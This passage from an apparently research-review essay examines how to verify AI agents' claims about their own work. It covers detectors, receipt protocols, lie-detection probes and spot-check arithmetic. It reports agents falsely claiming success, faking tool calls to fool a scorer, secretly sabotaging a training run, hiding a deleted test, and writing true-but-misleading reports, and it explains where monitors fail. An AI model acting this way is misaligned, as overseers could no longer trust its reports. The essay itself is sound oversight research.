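By this calculation, false successes made up about 7% of the detector's runs (0.10 × 0.50 ÷ 0.72) and about 45% of the judge's (0.10 × 0.58 ÷ 0.13), so the two programs evidently faced different mixtures of runs. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the mixture, and the detector scores higher on it too.

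The detector's highest score, 0.95 on AppWorld, is less useful because every run in that test had failed. The detector only had to separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, which a reader can already do from the agent's report. The score doesn't show whether the detector can tell true claims of success from false ones.

Even an accurate detector does not verify a claim, because it never compares the claim with a record of the event. If its only input is the final message, it scores "I pushed the change" the same whether or not the code host received a push. It also produces no evidence that a developer could show to the agent's operator or a customer.

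The detector also learns patterns specific to its setting. When Advani trained detectors on airline tasks and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the best average AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83. In another test, a model rewrote the last messages of 50 admitted failures so that they claimed success, and the detector changed its classification of only ten. The rewritten messages were false claims of success, so the detector was right to change those ten, and the 40 it didn't change are the greater worry, although Advani treats the ten changes as a weakness.

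A detector can still help choose which runs to check properly. It takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds. Advani recommends it only for this purpose, because half of the runs it flags at the 10% setting are false alarms.

### Planted errors, interested testers and replication

The best scores come from errors that the testers planted. A planted error usually clearly changes one detail, such as "3 emails" to "5 emails", and the record needed to expose it is always available. Natural errors are often harder to identify. An agent may do real work but overstate what it achieved. It may also run a test suite that tests nothing relevant, a case that Ghosh left out of the benchmark. Basu calls the constructed scenarios a necessary first step but says they are not enough to show how the checker would perform in practice.

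These tests also didn't include agents trained to get past the verifier. SAURON's creators hope that developers will use its verdicts as rewards in training, which would push agents to exploit its mistakes. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* acknowledges that SAURON's success against planted faults doesn't establish that it would withstand such training.

The designers of all three verifiers tested their own systems. They chose the errors, the competing systems and the settings those systems ran in, and each reported that their own system came first. Scale AI, which helped develop SAURON, also has a commercial interest because it sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. The runs in SAURON's main test came from an internal collection. Ghosh works at Cygnux Labs, which develops the software that the protocol runs on, but the software is free to use and the paper does not mention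 a paid version. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had no verifier to promote, and their finding that a model was too lenient counted against their own method.

None of the five papers reports an independent replication of its results. Ghosh had two separately written verifiers check the same 926 messages, and they agreed on every one, but both verifiers belong to the same project. Their agreement shows that the protocol's rules are precise, but it doesn't show whether the messages resemble what agents would send in practice. This test would be the easiest of the five papers' tests for outsiders to repeat, because Ghosh has published the benchmark and the software. Basu describes the scenarios and code as open source, but the paper omits the link to them for anonymous review.

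## Can any protocol detect that an agent is lying?

Better software could prevent many of the errors that verifiers made in these tests. But a verifier that only compares reports with records will still leave some false claims undetected, however good its software is:

1. The verifier's verdict depends only on the report and the records it has.
2. For some claims, two different situations would produce the same report and the same records, although the claim is true in one and false in the other.
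3. The verifier must therefore give the claim the same verdict in both situations.
4. The verifier never marks a false claim as supported.
5. It therefore can't mark this claim as supported in either situation, even though the claim is true in one of them.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are assumptions, and the other two follow from them. Let R(s) be the report and E(s) the records that a situation s produces, and let V be the rule that turns them into a verdict. Step 3 is then

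if R(s) = R(t) and E(s) = E(t), then V(R(s), E(s)) = V(R(t), E(t)).

Deciding at random some of the time doesn't help the verifier, because its probability of marking the claim as supported is still the same whether the claim is true or false. A verifier that is allowed to endorse at most 1% of the false claims of this kind can therefore endorse at most 1% of the matching true ones.

The sixth sentence of the refund report, "The cause was a rounding error, so the fix is safe", is a claim of this kind. The agent could have opened the same 31 files, made the same edits, passed the same tests and pushed the same code in two different situations. In the first, refund.py rounded amounts too early and the agent corrected it. In the second, the payment company sometimes sent the program a wrong amount, and the new rounding happens to hide the problem in the cases the tests cover. Customers will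 then still get wrong refunds, but the developer's records contain nothing from the payment company that would reveal it. Agents do make such mistakes, and *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* lists faulty technical explanations as one of its four categories of misreporting.

### False statements and lies

A false claim is not necessarily a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false, and notes that everyday usage usually also requires an intention to deceive. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a test of honesty in language models, similarly defines a model as accurate if its beliefs match the facts and honest if its statements match its beliefs.

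The claim "I pushed the change" can therefore turn out in four ways.

| | The agent believes it pushed | The agent believes it did not push |
|---|---|---|
| **The push happened** | True and honest | True, although the agent believed it was false |
| **No push happened** | An honest mistake | A lie |

The code host's receipt shows the developer whether the push went through (the row), but not whether the agent believed it had (the column). A receipt in *Notarized Agents*, for example, has no field for what the agent believed. An agent might see a connection error, conclude that its push had failed and report success anyway. If the push had gone through, the receipt would support the claim even though the agent had tried to deceive the developer.

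Records of what the agent saw can be evidence of what it believed. If a test program returned "3 failed" and the agent then wrote "All tests pass", it probably had reason to know that its claim was false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) counts such a statement as a knowing falsehood, because it treats a model as believing whatever its context clearly establishes. That rule is practical for labelling data, but a model can overlook a line in a long context, so the transcript alone doesn't show whether the agent ignored the failure or missed it.

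OverclaimBench has the same difficulty because it compares agents' reports with transcripts rather than with the agents' beliefs. Smyth and colleagues also avoided questioning the agents afterwards, to reduce the risk that the models would recognise the test.

In their results, agents that had seen under 10% of the material were roughly as likely to claim a complete review as agents that had seen almost everything. This counts against the innocent explanation that agents overclaimed mainly because they lost track of a few files. If that were so, the overclaims should be concentrated in reviews that were nearly complete.

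This doesn't prove that the agents knew their reports were false. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if training tasks were always easy enough for models to do what they reported, training never separated doing the work from claiming to have done it. A model could then have learned to end a task by claiming to have completed it, whether or not it had.

*Why do models task game* also leaves open how much of models' cheating is intended to deceive and how much is a habit that happens to deceive. It found that models that cheated more on agent tasks also more often invented plausible answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a nonexistent command-line tool. This may point to a general tendency to bluff, although the two behaviours could also share another cause, such as the developer's priorities in training.

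### True sentences that mislead

Suppose the agent in the refund repair had written only this: "I changed refund.py. The test service ran the tests, and they passed. I pushed the change." The records support all three sentences. Most readers would conclude that the pushed code had passed the tests, but no recorded test run covers the edit at 14:10.

Checking each claim doesn't expose the problem. If every sentence is true in all the situations compatible with the records, so is the whole report. The false impression comes from the reader's inference that the tests covered the final code. Splitting the report into smaller claims can't help, because that inference isn't in the text.

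An agent that wrote this report would not have lied under Cooney and colleagues' definition, even if it had arranged the sentences to mislead. Hollinsworth and colleagues say explicitly that their detector is not meant to find statements that are misleading but true.

OverclaimBench catches some of these reports because its judge looks in every incomplete review for an admission that it is incomplete, even if the agent never claimed to have read everything. A verifier could similarly check a list of conclusions that matter to the reader, such as "the final code passed the tests", whether or not the agent stated them. But it would miss false impressions about anything not on the list.

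### More records

Better records would eliminate many of the pairs of situations in step 2, but some could remain. If ten independent yes-or-no facts about a run are unknown, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. Each record that settles one fact halves that number, so records of nine of the facts leave two combinations. Those records still don't settle a claim that depends on the tenth fact, and some facts, such as what Alice said in a corridor, may never be recorded.

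Additional records also help only if the agent can't write them. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. An agent that can fake tool calls can make a failed run look successful.

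However, the argument applies only to claims that the records leave open. A lie about something the records cover can still be shown to be false. If the code host is honest and keeps a complete record of pushes, an agent that pushed nothing will contradict that record by saying "I pushed the change". A deceptive agent has to keep every false statement consistent with all the records it can't alter, which becomes harder as independent services record more of its work.

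Ghosh's verifier rejected or flagged almost all the false messages in its test without any information about what the senders believed. Ghosh calls these messages lies, but a confused agent could have sent some of them in good faith. An agent deciding whether to pay a refund needs to know whether a person approved it, and can refuse an unapproved request without determining whether the sender lied.

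### Asking the agent

A developer could also question the agent about its report. The argument still applies, because the questions and answers make the report longer, and a sufficiently consistent liar could give the same answers as an honest agent. But current agents are not perfectly consistent liars, so their answers can be useful evidence.

In one experiment that Anthropic describes, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training run by replacing numbers the run needed with zeros. It let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only after being asked directly about its work. Agents also sometimes admit to false reports in ordinary coding sessions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* collected such admissions and found that dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and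 execution time. Because the study began with agents that had admitted the problem, it can't show how many others would have kept denying it.

An admission doesn't prove that the agent lied, either. To produce training data for a detector, Cooney and colleagues asked models "did you lie in the last message?" and had to discard cases in which a model that had been honest confessed to lying. A developer who presses an agent hard enough may therefore get a false confession.

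*ALEval do language models lie about reward hacking* uses models' actions as a stand-in for their beliefs. It gives models coding tasks that tempt them to cheat, then asks whether they did. A model that cheated and answers "no" has given a false answer, but it may not have recognised its shortcut as cheating.

Training can make a model more forthcoming. In tests on models prompted or trained to lie, Anthropic got its best results by training them further to be honest in general. This is little help to a developer who can't retrain the agent, and the retrained model would not be quite the same model that wrote the report.

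### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes shows what the agent had noticed. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes an agent that had to convert a set of software tests. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test. In its report, it then listed "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick and didn't mention the deletion in that entry.

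The agent's reasoning is good evidence that it knew it had deleted the test. The reasoning is weaker evidence that the agent intended to deceive, because the agent also wrote that most of the core functionality was intact and may have considered the deletion unimportant. Zhang found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

A model's written reasoning may become less dependable as evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to several incidents in which developers accidentally put pressure on this reasoning during training, which can make it a worse guide to what the model is doing. They also note that models can do more and more without writing any reasoning. Cooney and colleagues warn that more capable models may learn to control their reasoning so that a monitor finds nothing suspicious in it.

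### Reading the model's activations

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Anyone with the model's parameters, its exact input and its output could in principle recompute them all. Even with this complete record of the computation, a verifier would still need a way to infer the model's beliefs from the numbers. A probe is a small program meant to do this. Researchers train it on activations from statements they have already labelled honest or dishonest.

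Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four lie detectors, two of them probes. The Apollo probe reads activations from the model's answer, while the Did-You-Lie probe reads them as the model answers a question about whether it lied. The third detector uses 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for patterns in how strongly the model favours each answer. The fourth is a separate language model that reads the model's reasoning and answer.

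The first test used instructions that prompted 31 models to lie when answering trivia questions. The second test used 13 models that the researchers had trained to conceal something. One had learned to believe its user was female. It used feminine grammatical forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing would score 0.5.

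| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the test was biased in its favour because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

To label a statement as a lie when testing any lie detector, researchers must first show that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, uses data in which a reply counts as a lie if a model instructed to deceive gives a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Tests like this can't include lies that leave no evidence in any setting, so their scores don't measure how often detectors would catch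 such lies.

Published error rates can also depend on small technical choices. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that the original Apollo probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the share of deceptive answers caught to 73.2%. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes but may still be useful alongside other checks.

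Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results with a more complex probe, trained on about 153,000 examples. It combines activations from several layers, whereas each probe that Cooney and colleagues tested used a single layer. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to pursue it, so only its denial was a lie. The researchers removed the written reasoning from the transcripts, which left both sets with the same structure.

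As the argument predicts, a verifier that reads only the text can't tell the lies from the honest denials. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. It could tell them apart because it had information from outside the report and the records, so step 1 of the argument did not apply to it.

The result is promising, but an alarm from a probe doesn't prove that a statement is a lie. If 100 of 10,000 statements were lies and the error rates stayed the same, the probe would catch 94 lies and raise 297 false alarms, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong. Most of the probe's training data is also artificial, and only 5.5% of the examples contain reasoning.

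Researchers can partly address this by testing detectors on falsehoods they didn't create. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests follow-up questions and probes on censored Chinese models. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes detect deception when such models lie about politically sensitive topics under pressure. Cooney and colleagues did not test models trained to evade the detectors, but they consider doing so an important next step.

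A probe also needs access to the model's activations. A developer who rents an agent based on a proprietary model usually lacks that access and would have to rely on the company that runs the model to report the probe's result. If the developer distrusts that company, the reported result is no better evidence than the company's own log.

### Penalties without certain detection

A developer can discourage false claims without catching every one. Suppose an operator gains $100 from each false claim that its agent makes, and an audit would expose one such claim in ten. If the operator keeps the $100 either way, a penalty of more than $1,000 makes false claims unprofitable on average. In general, for a gain g and a probability of detection d, the penalty L must satisfy

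L > g ÷ d.

The required penalty grows as detection becomes less likely. If no audit could refute the claim, d is zero and no penalty is large enough. For example, an audit might be unable to refute an operator's claim that Alice approved a change in an unrecorded conversation if she can't remember what she said.

Such a penalty doesn't require the developer to prove that anyone lied. A contract can make the operator pay for any false claim, whether it was a lie or an honest mistake, which gives the operator a reason to prevent both. But a cautious operator may have its agent report less, or word its claims so vaguely that nobody can refute them.

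AI developers can apply a similar penalty in training by giving lower rewards for false reports, but results so far are mixed. OpenAI reported that this reduced false claims by its o3 model, but the later GPT-5.6 models still misled in most of the reviews they left incomplete. In a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited by Smyth and colleagues, standard safety training removed a learned pattern of misbehaviour from chat-like tests but not from agent tasks. A grader can penalise only the false reports it catches, so if it sees only the final message, training may favour false reports that are harder to catch.

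## What can a verifier do with a claim it has marked unsupported?

Although records cannot settle every claim, many unsupported claims lack evidence only because nobody has looked for it yet. The developer in the refund repair can rerun the tests and ask Alice whether she approved the change.

Some follow-ups establish whether a claim is true, while others make it unnecessary to find out. For example, if Alice approves the change today, it has the approval it needs, even though the developer still doesn't know whether she approved it before the push.

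| Follow-up | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the final state | That something is the case now | How it came about, and what else the agent did |
| Fetch a cited page again | That the page now contains the stated text | Whether the agent opened it, and whether the page is right |
| Rerun a test or calculation | The result for the version and inputs used | Whether the agent ran it, and cases it does not cover |
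| Ask a second party | What that person saw or did, if the developer trusts them | Anything they did not see |
| Request a receipt | An event that an attester recorded | Unrecorded events, and whether the result still holds |
| Act only on the supported part | Nothing new | The unsupported claim itself |

### Inspecting the state and repeating the work

The quickest way to check a claim that something is now true is often to look at the final state. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a study that observed people using a web browser agent. The agent's log for one food order listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two.

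*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* tested verifiers on this kind of fault by planting actions that ran but changed nothing. SAURON and Archipelago caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms. Gandalf could also inspect the state, but even with the log it flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. A verifier that can inspect the state still has to compare it with the change the agent claims to have made, and it may not do so.

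Reading a file doesn't change it, so inspecting the 40 files can't support the agent's claim that "I read all 40 files". The developer could instead have a person or another agent read the nine files missing from the log. That would complete the review, but it wouldn't show what the first agent read.

To check the claim "All tests pass", the developer should run the team's own copy of the tests on the pushed code, on a machine the agent can't reach. A pass supports the claim for that version of the code, and a failure normally contradicts it. Some tests give different results on the same code, for instance because they depend on the time of day, so one run may not be enough.

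An experiment could also test the claim that the cause was a rounding error. The developer could collect payments that led to wrong refunds, confirm the amounts with the payment company, and run the old and new versions of refund.py on the confirmed amounts. If the versions differ only in how they round, and only the old one produces wrong refunds, then rounding caused those errors, though other wrong refunds may have had another cause.

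SAURON can repeat calculations in a scratch copy of the agent's files. It stores the code and the output, so its evidence verifier can check any claim that cites them. Its instructions for spreadsheets are to scan every sheet, because one sheet can be clean while others contain errors.

A verifier that rechecks a claim with the same tool may repeat the same mistake, so it should use a different source where it can, such as the code host's own list of files. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) studied agents that used tools with misleadingly worded output and found that they overclaimed in 62% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of error. An agent might, for example, treat the number of search results as the total for a whole archive. Clearer wording cut errors about completeness from 62% to zero, but agents still misreported where identifiers came from in 94% of answers.

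### Cross-checking agents without receipts

When Basu's harness can't record an agent's tool calls, the checker examines the finished answer in five ways:

1. It checks that the answer has the expected format, for instance that a share price is a number.
2. It fetches every cited web address and compares the page with what the agent reported.
3. It repeats calculations and other deterministic computations.
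4. It looks for inconsistent or implausible dates, such as a news article from the future.
5. For important claims, it looks up the same fact in an independent source.

This adds 200 to 500 milliseconds, so Basu uses it only where receipts are unavailable.

Format and date checks can expose a false claim but can't support a true one, because an invented share price can pass them too. An independent source can support a claim, but if it disagrees with the agent, either could be wrong. If an agent reports a closing price of $150 and a financial service gives $148.50, the verifier has to check whether both figures are for the same day and market before it marks the claim as contradicted.

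Fetching pages again caught 78.4% of the fabricated web addresses in Basu's constructed test. An agent can also cite a real page it never opened. If that page contains the stated fact, fetching it again supports the fact but not the agent's claim to have read it there.

Basu flags a citation as fabricated if the page is missing or its content differs from what the agent reported. This wrongly flags an agent that accurately cited a page which later changed. If a fetch fails and the verifier has no copy of the page from the time of the run, it should leave the claim marked as unsupported rather than fabricated.

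### A second party who can see the result

The developer can ask Alice whether she approved the change, and should show her the exact version because she may have approved an earlier one. Her answer would be evidence from outside the agent, which is useful if the developer doubts the agent, though she could misremember.

A second party may also discourage false claims. In Advani's customer-service runs, false successes made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state. A customer who can see that the problem remains may say so before the agent writes its last message.

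Advani presents this explanation only as a hypothesis, because one set of tasks, telecom, had such a customer and it produced just 15 false successes. Agents also completed 89% of the telecom tasks, compared with 78% of the airline and retail tasks, so the failures may have been of a different kind. The method of finding false successes could also matter, because it searched for set phrases, some of which concerned refunds.

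The AppWorld runs give weaker evidence in the same direction. Agents claimed success in 65.2% of failures on Amazon shopping tasks and 94.5% of failures on Spotify music tasks. Advani suggests that a failed purchase is harder to hide.

The developer can also question the agent, but only to find out where to look. The agents that Xu and colleagues tested could usually answer questions about their own work. If the agent names the command it used to run the tests, the developer knows which record to request but still has only the agent's word that the tests passed.

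### Requesting a receipt and acting on the supported part

When evidence exists but Ghosh's verifier can't use it, the verifier returns the claim with an explanation. If it can't interpret a web address, for example, it includes instructions for writing the address so that an honest sender can correct the message and try again. But asking for a correction can't produce a record of an event that no attester observed, such as a conversation between Alice and a colleague.

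If an approval is missing, the developer can ask for a new one, which should identify exactly what it covers. In Ghosh's protocol, a person's approval of one tool call can also cover a later request with identical details. An approval for a $50 refund on order 81 could therefore cover two such refunds, unless the details include something unique, such as a request number. Alice's approval should include a hash of the change so that nobody can reuse it for a later version.

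Until the evidence arrives, the developer can act on what is already supported. The records show that the agent's push changed only refund.py. That is enough to begin a code review, but the developer should keep the change out of the live payments program until the tests have passed on the final code and Alice has approved it.

Basu lets operators choose how strict this process is. A trading agent might block any response with an unresolved contradiction, while a general assistant might deliver it with a warning. The setting should depend on how the response will be used, since acting on a false claim does little harm if the action is easy to undo.

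### Spot checks

A developer who receives many reports may have time to check only some of the claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb, not full review.

Suppose that each claim has an independent one-in-ten chance of being checked, and that a check always exposes a false claim. Each false claim then has a 90% chance of escaping. If there are ten, the chance that all of them escape is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the developer finds at least one about 65% of the time. For k false claims and a share f of claims checked,

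P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| False claims | Chance of finding at least one by checking a tenth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

If ten claims are false, the developer finds one on average and misses the other nine. Checking about 26% of all claims would give the developer a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Imperfect checks lower these figures. If each check caught a false claim only 78.4% of the time, as in Basu's test of web addresses, checking a tenth of the claims would catch at least one of ten false ones about 56% of the time.

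Spot checks are most useful across many reports, where random checks can show how often an agent is right about a particular kind of claim. If 100 randomly chosen claims of that kind all prove true, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of such claims are false. Spot checks are less useful for a single report. The median report in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions contained only four claims, so if one was false, checking one at random would find it only a quarter of the time.

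That estimate requires a random choice made after the agent has written its reports. For a single important decision, the developer should instead check the claims that the decision depends on.

### What the checks cost

| Check | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|
| Verifying a message in Ghosh's protocol | 0.8 to 1.2 milliseconds |
| Basu's receipt check | Under 15 milliseconds per response |
| Basu's cross-checks | 200 to 500 milliseconds per response |
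| SAURON | About $0.12 per criterion |
| A person checking a web agent's answer | Almost four minutes |
| A zero-knowledge proof that a model ran correctly | Minutes per query |

These checks test different things, so the one that takes the least effort is not always the most worthwhile. A receipt check takes milliseconds, but only if the receipt already exists.

The SAURON figure comes from dividing the $297.69 cost of its main test by 2,586 criteria. Checking a single claim would probably cost more, because SAURON saves money by grouping criteria that need the same evidence and investigating them together. When the researchers turned off this grouping in a smaller test, the cost rose by 63%.

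Searching for any sign of a problem also costs more than checking a specific event, because ruling out one type of error can require examining the whole log. On TRAIL, the collection of real agent logs, SAURON cost $841 for 148 logs, or about $5.70 each.

A check is worth making if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

c < p × d × L

where c is the cost of the check, p is the probability that the claim is false, d is the probability that the check would reveal this, and L is the loss the developer would then avoid. If a claim has a 5% chance of being false, acting on it wrongly would cost $100, and the check catches 90% of such errors, the check is worth up to $4.50. By this measure a few cents for an automated check is easy to justify, while a person's time often isn't.

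### Showing the result to people

A developer reading "All tests pass" needs to know whether anyone ran the tests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each outcome claim to the action that verified it and marking the claim if the log has no such action. In the refund repair, a label beside the sentence could read "Tests passed at 14:02; no run recorded after the 14:10 edit."

The verifier should keep unsupported sentences visible, since many are true and some may warn of a real risk. It should also label each one with the missing evidence, because the developer can't tell from "unsupported" alone what to do next. For example, the label beside "Alice approved it" could read "No approval record received."

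Showing people more information doesn't necessarily help them find errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed a task's requirements and marked each with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Each mark linked to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether the agent's answers were correct, using this interface for some tasks and an ordinary log display for others. Half of the answers were wrong.

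| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new interface did not help them catch more errors. It helped them reject wrong answers faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it when they used the new interface, which could make them less likely to look again.

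The study is small, and the uncertainty around most of these differences is large. The ticks were also based on the agent's own reasoning, so the interface showed a green tick if the agent wrongly concluded it had met a requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that such ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The result is a good reason not to give a green tick to a claim that rests on the agent's word, but it doesn't show how people would respond to ticks based on outside records.

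*HANSEL* (2026) tested another interface, which lets people inspect the evidence behind a web agent's answer. Participants judged 82.1% of answers correctly with it and 75.0% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even with the evidence, they misjudged about a third of the wrong answers.

### The case against labelling everything

Readers may stop noticing labels that appear on most sentences. This could easily happen with agent reports, because almost two-thirds of the harder claims in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's hand check had no support in the log. A developer who saw that many warnings every day would have trouble picking out the one that mattered.

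Readers may also take "unsupported" to mean "false". In Basu's test, most claims without tool evidence were correct, so a developer who rejected all such claims would discard more true statements than false ones and might ignore an accurate warning from the agent.

Earlier research found that labels on AI-generated images can make people less likely to believe misleading ones. But as *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) points out, that research tested only misleading images, so it couldn't show whether labels also affect belief in true posts. A test of labels on agent reports should therefore also include true claims that lack evidence.

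Basu warns that the label "fully verified" can create a false sense of security, because it means only that a claim agrees with the tool's output, which may be wrong. For a claim about email, "matches the mail server's reply" would be more accurate.

These objections apply only to labelling every sentence equally. An interface could instead show warnings only beside the claims that the reader's next decision depends on, and give the other verdicts on request. For a developer deciding whether to release the refund repair, those are the claims about the tests, the approval and the safety of the fix. The claim "I read all 40 files" would need a prominent label if the developer had asked for a full security review, but it matters less if the repair passes good tests.
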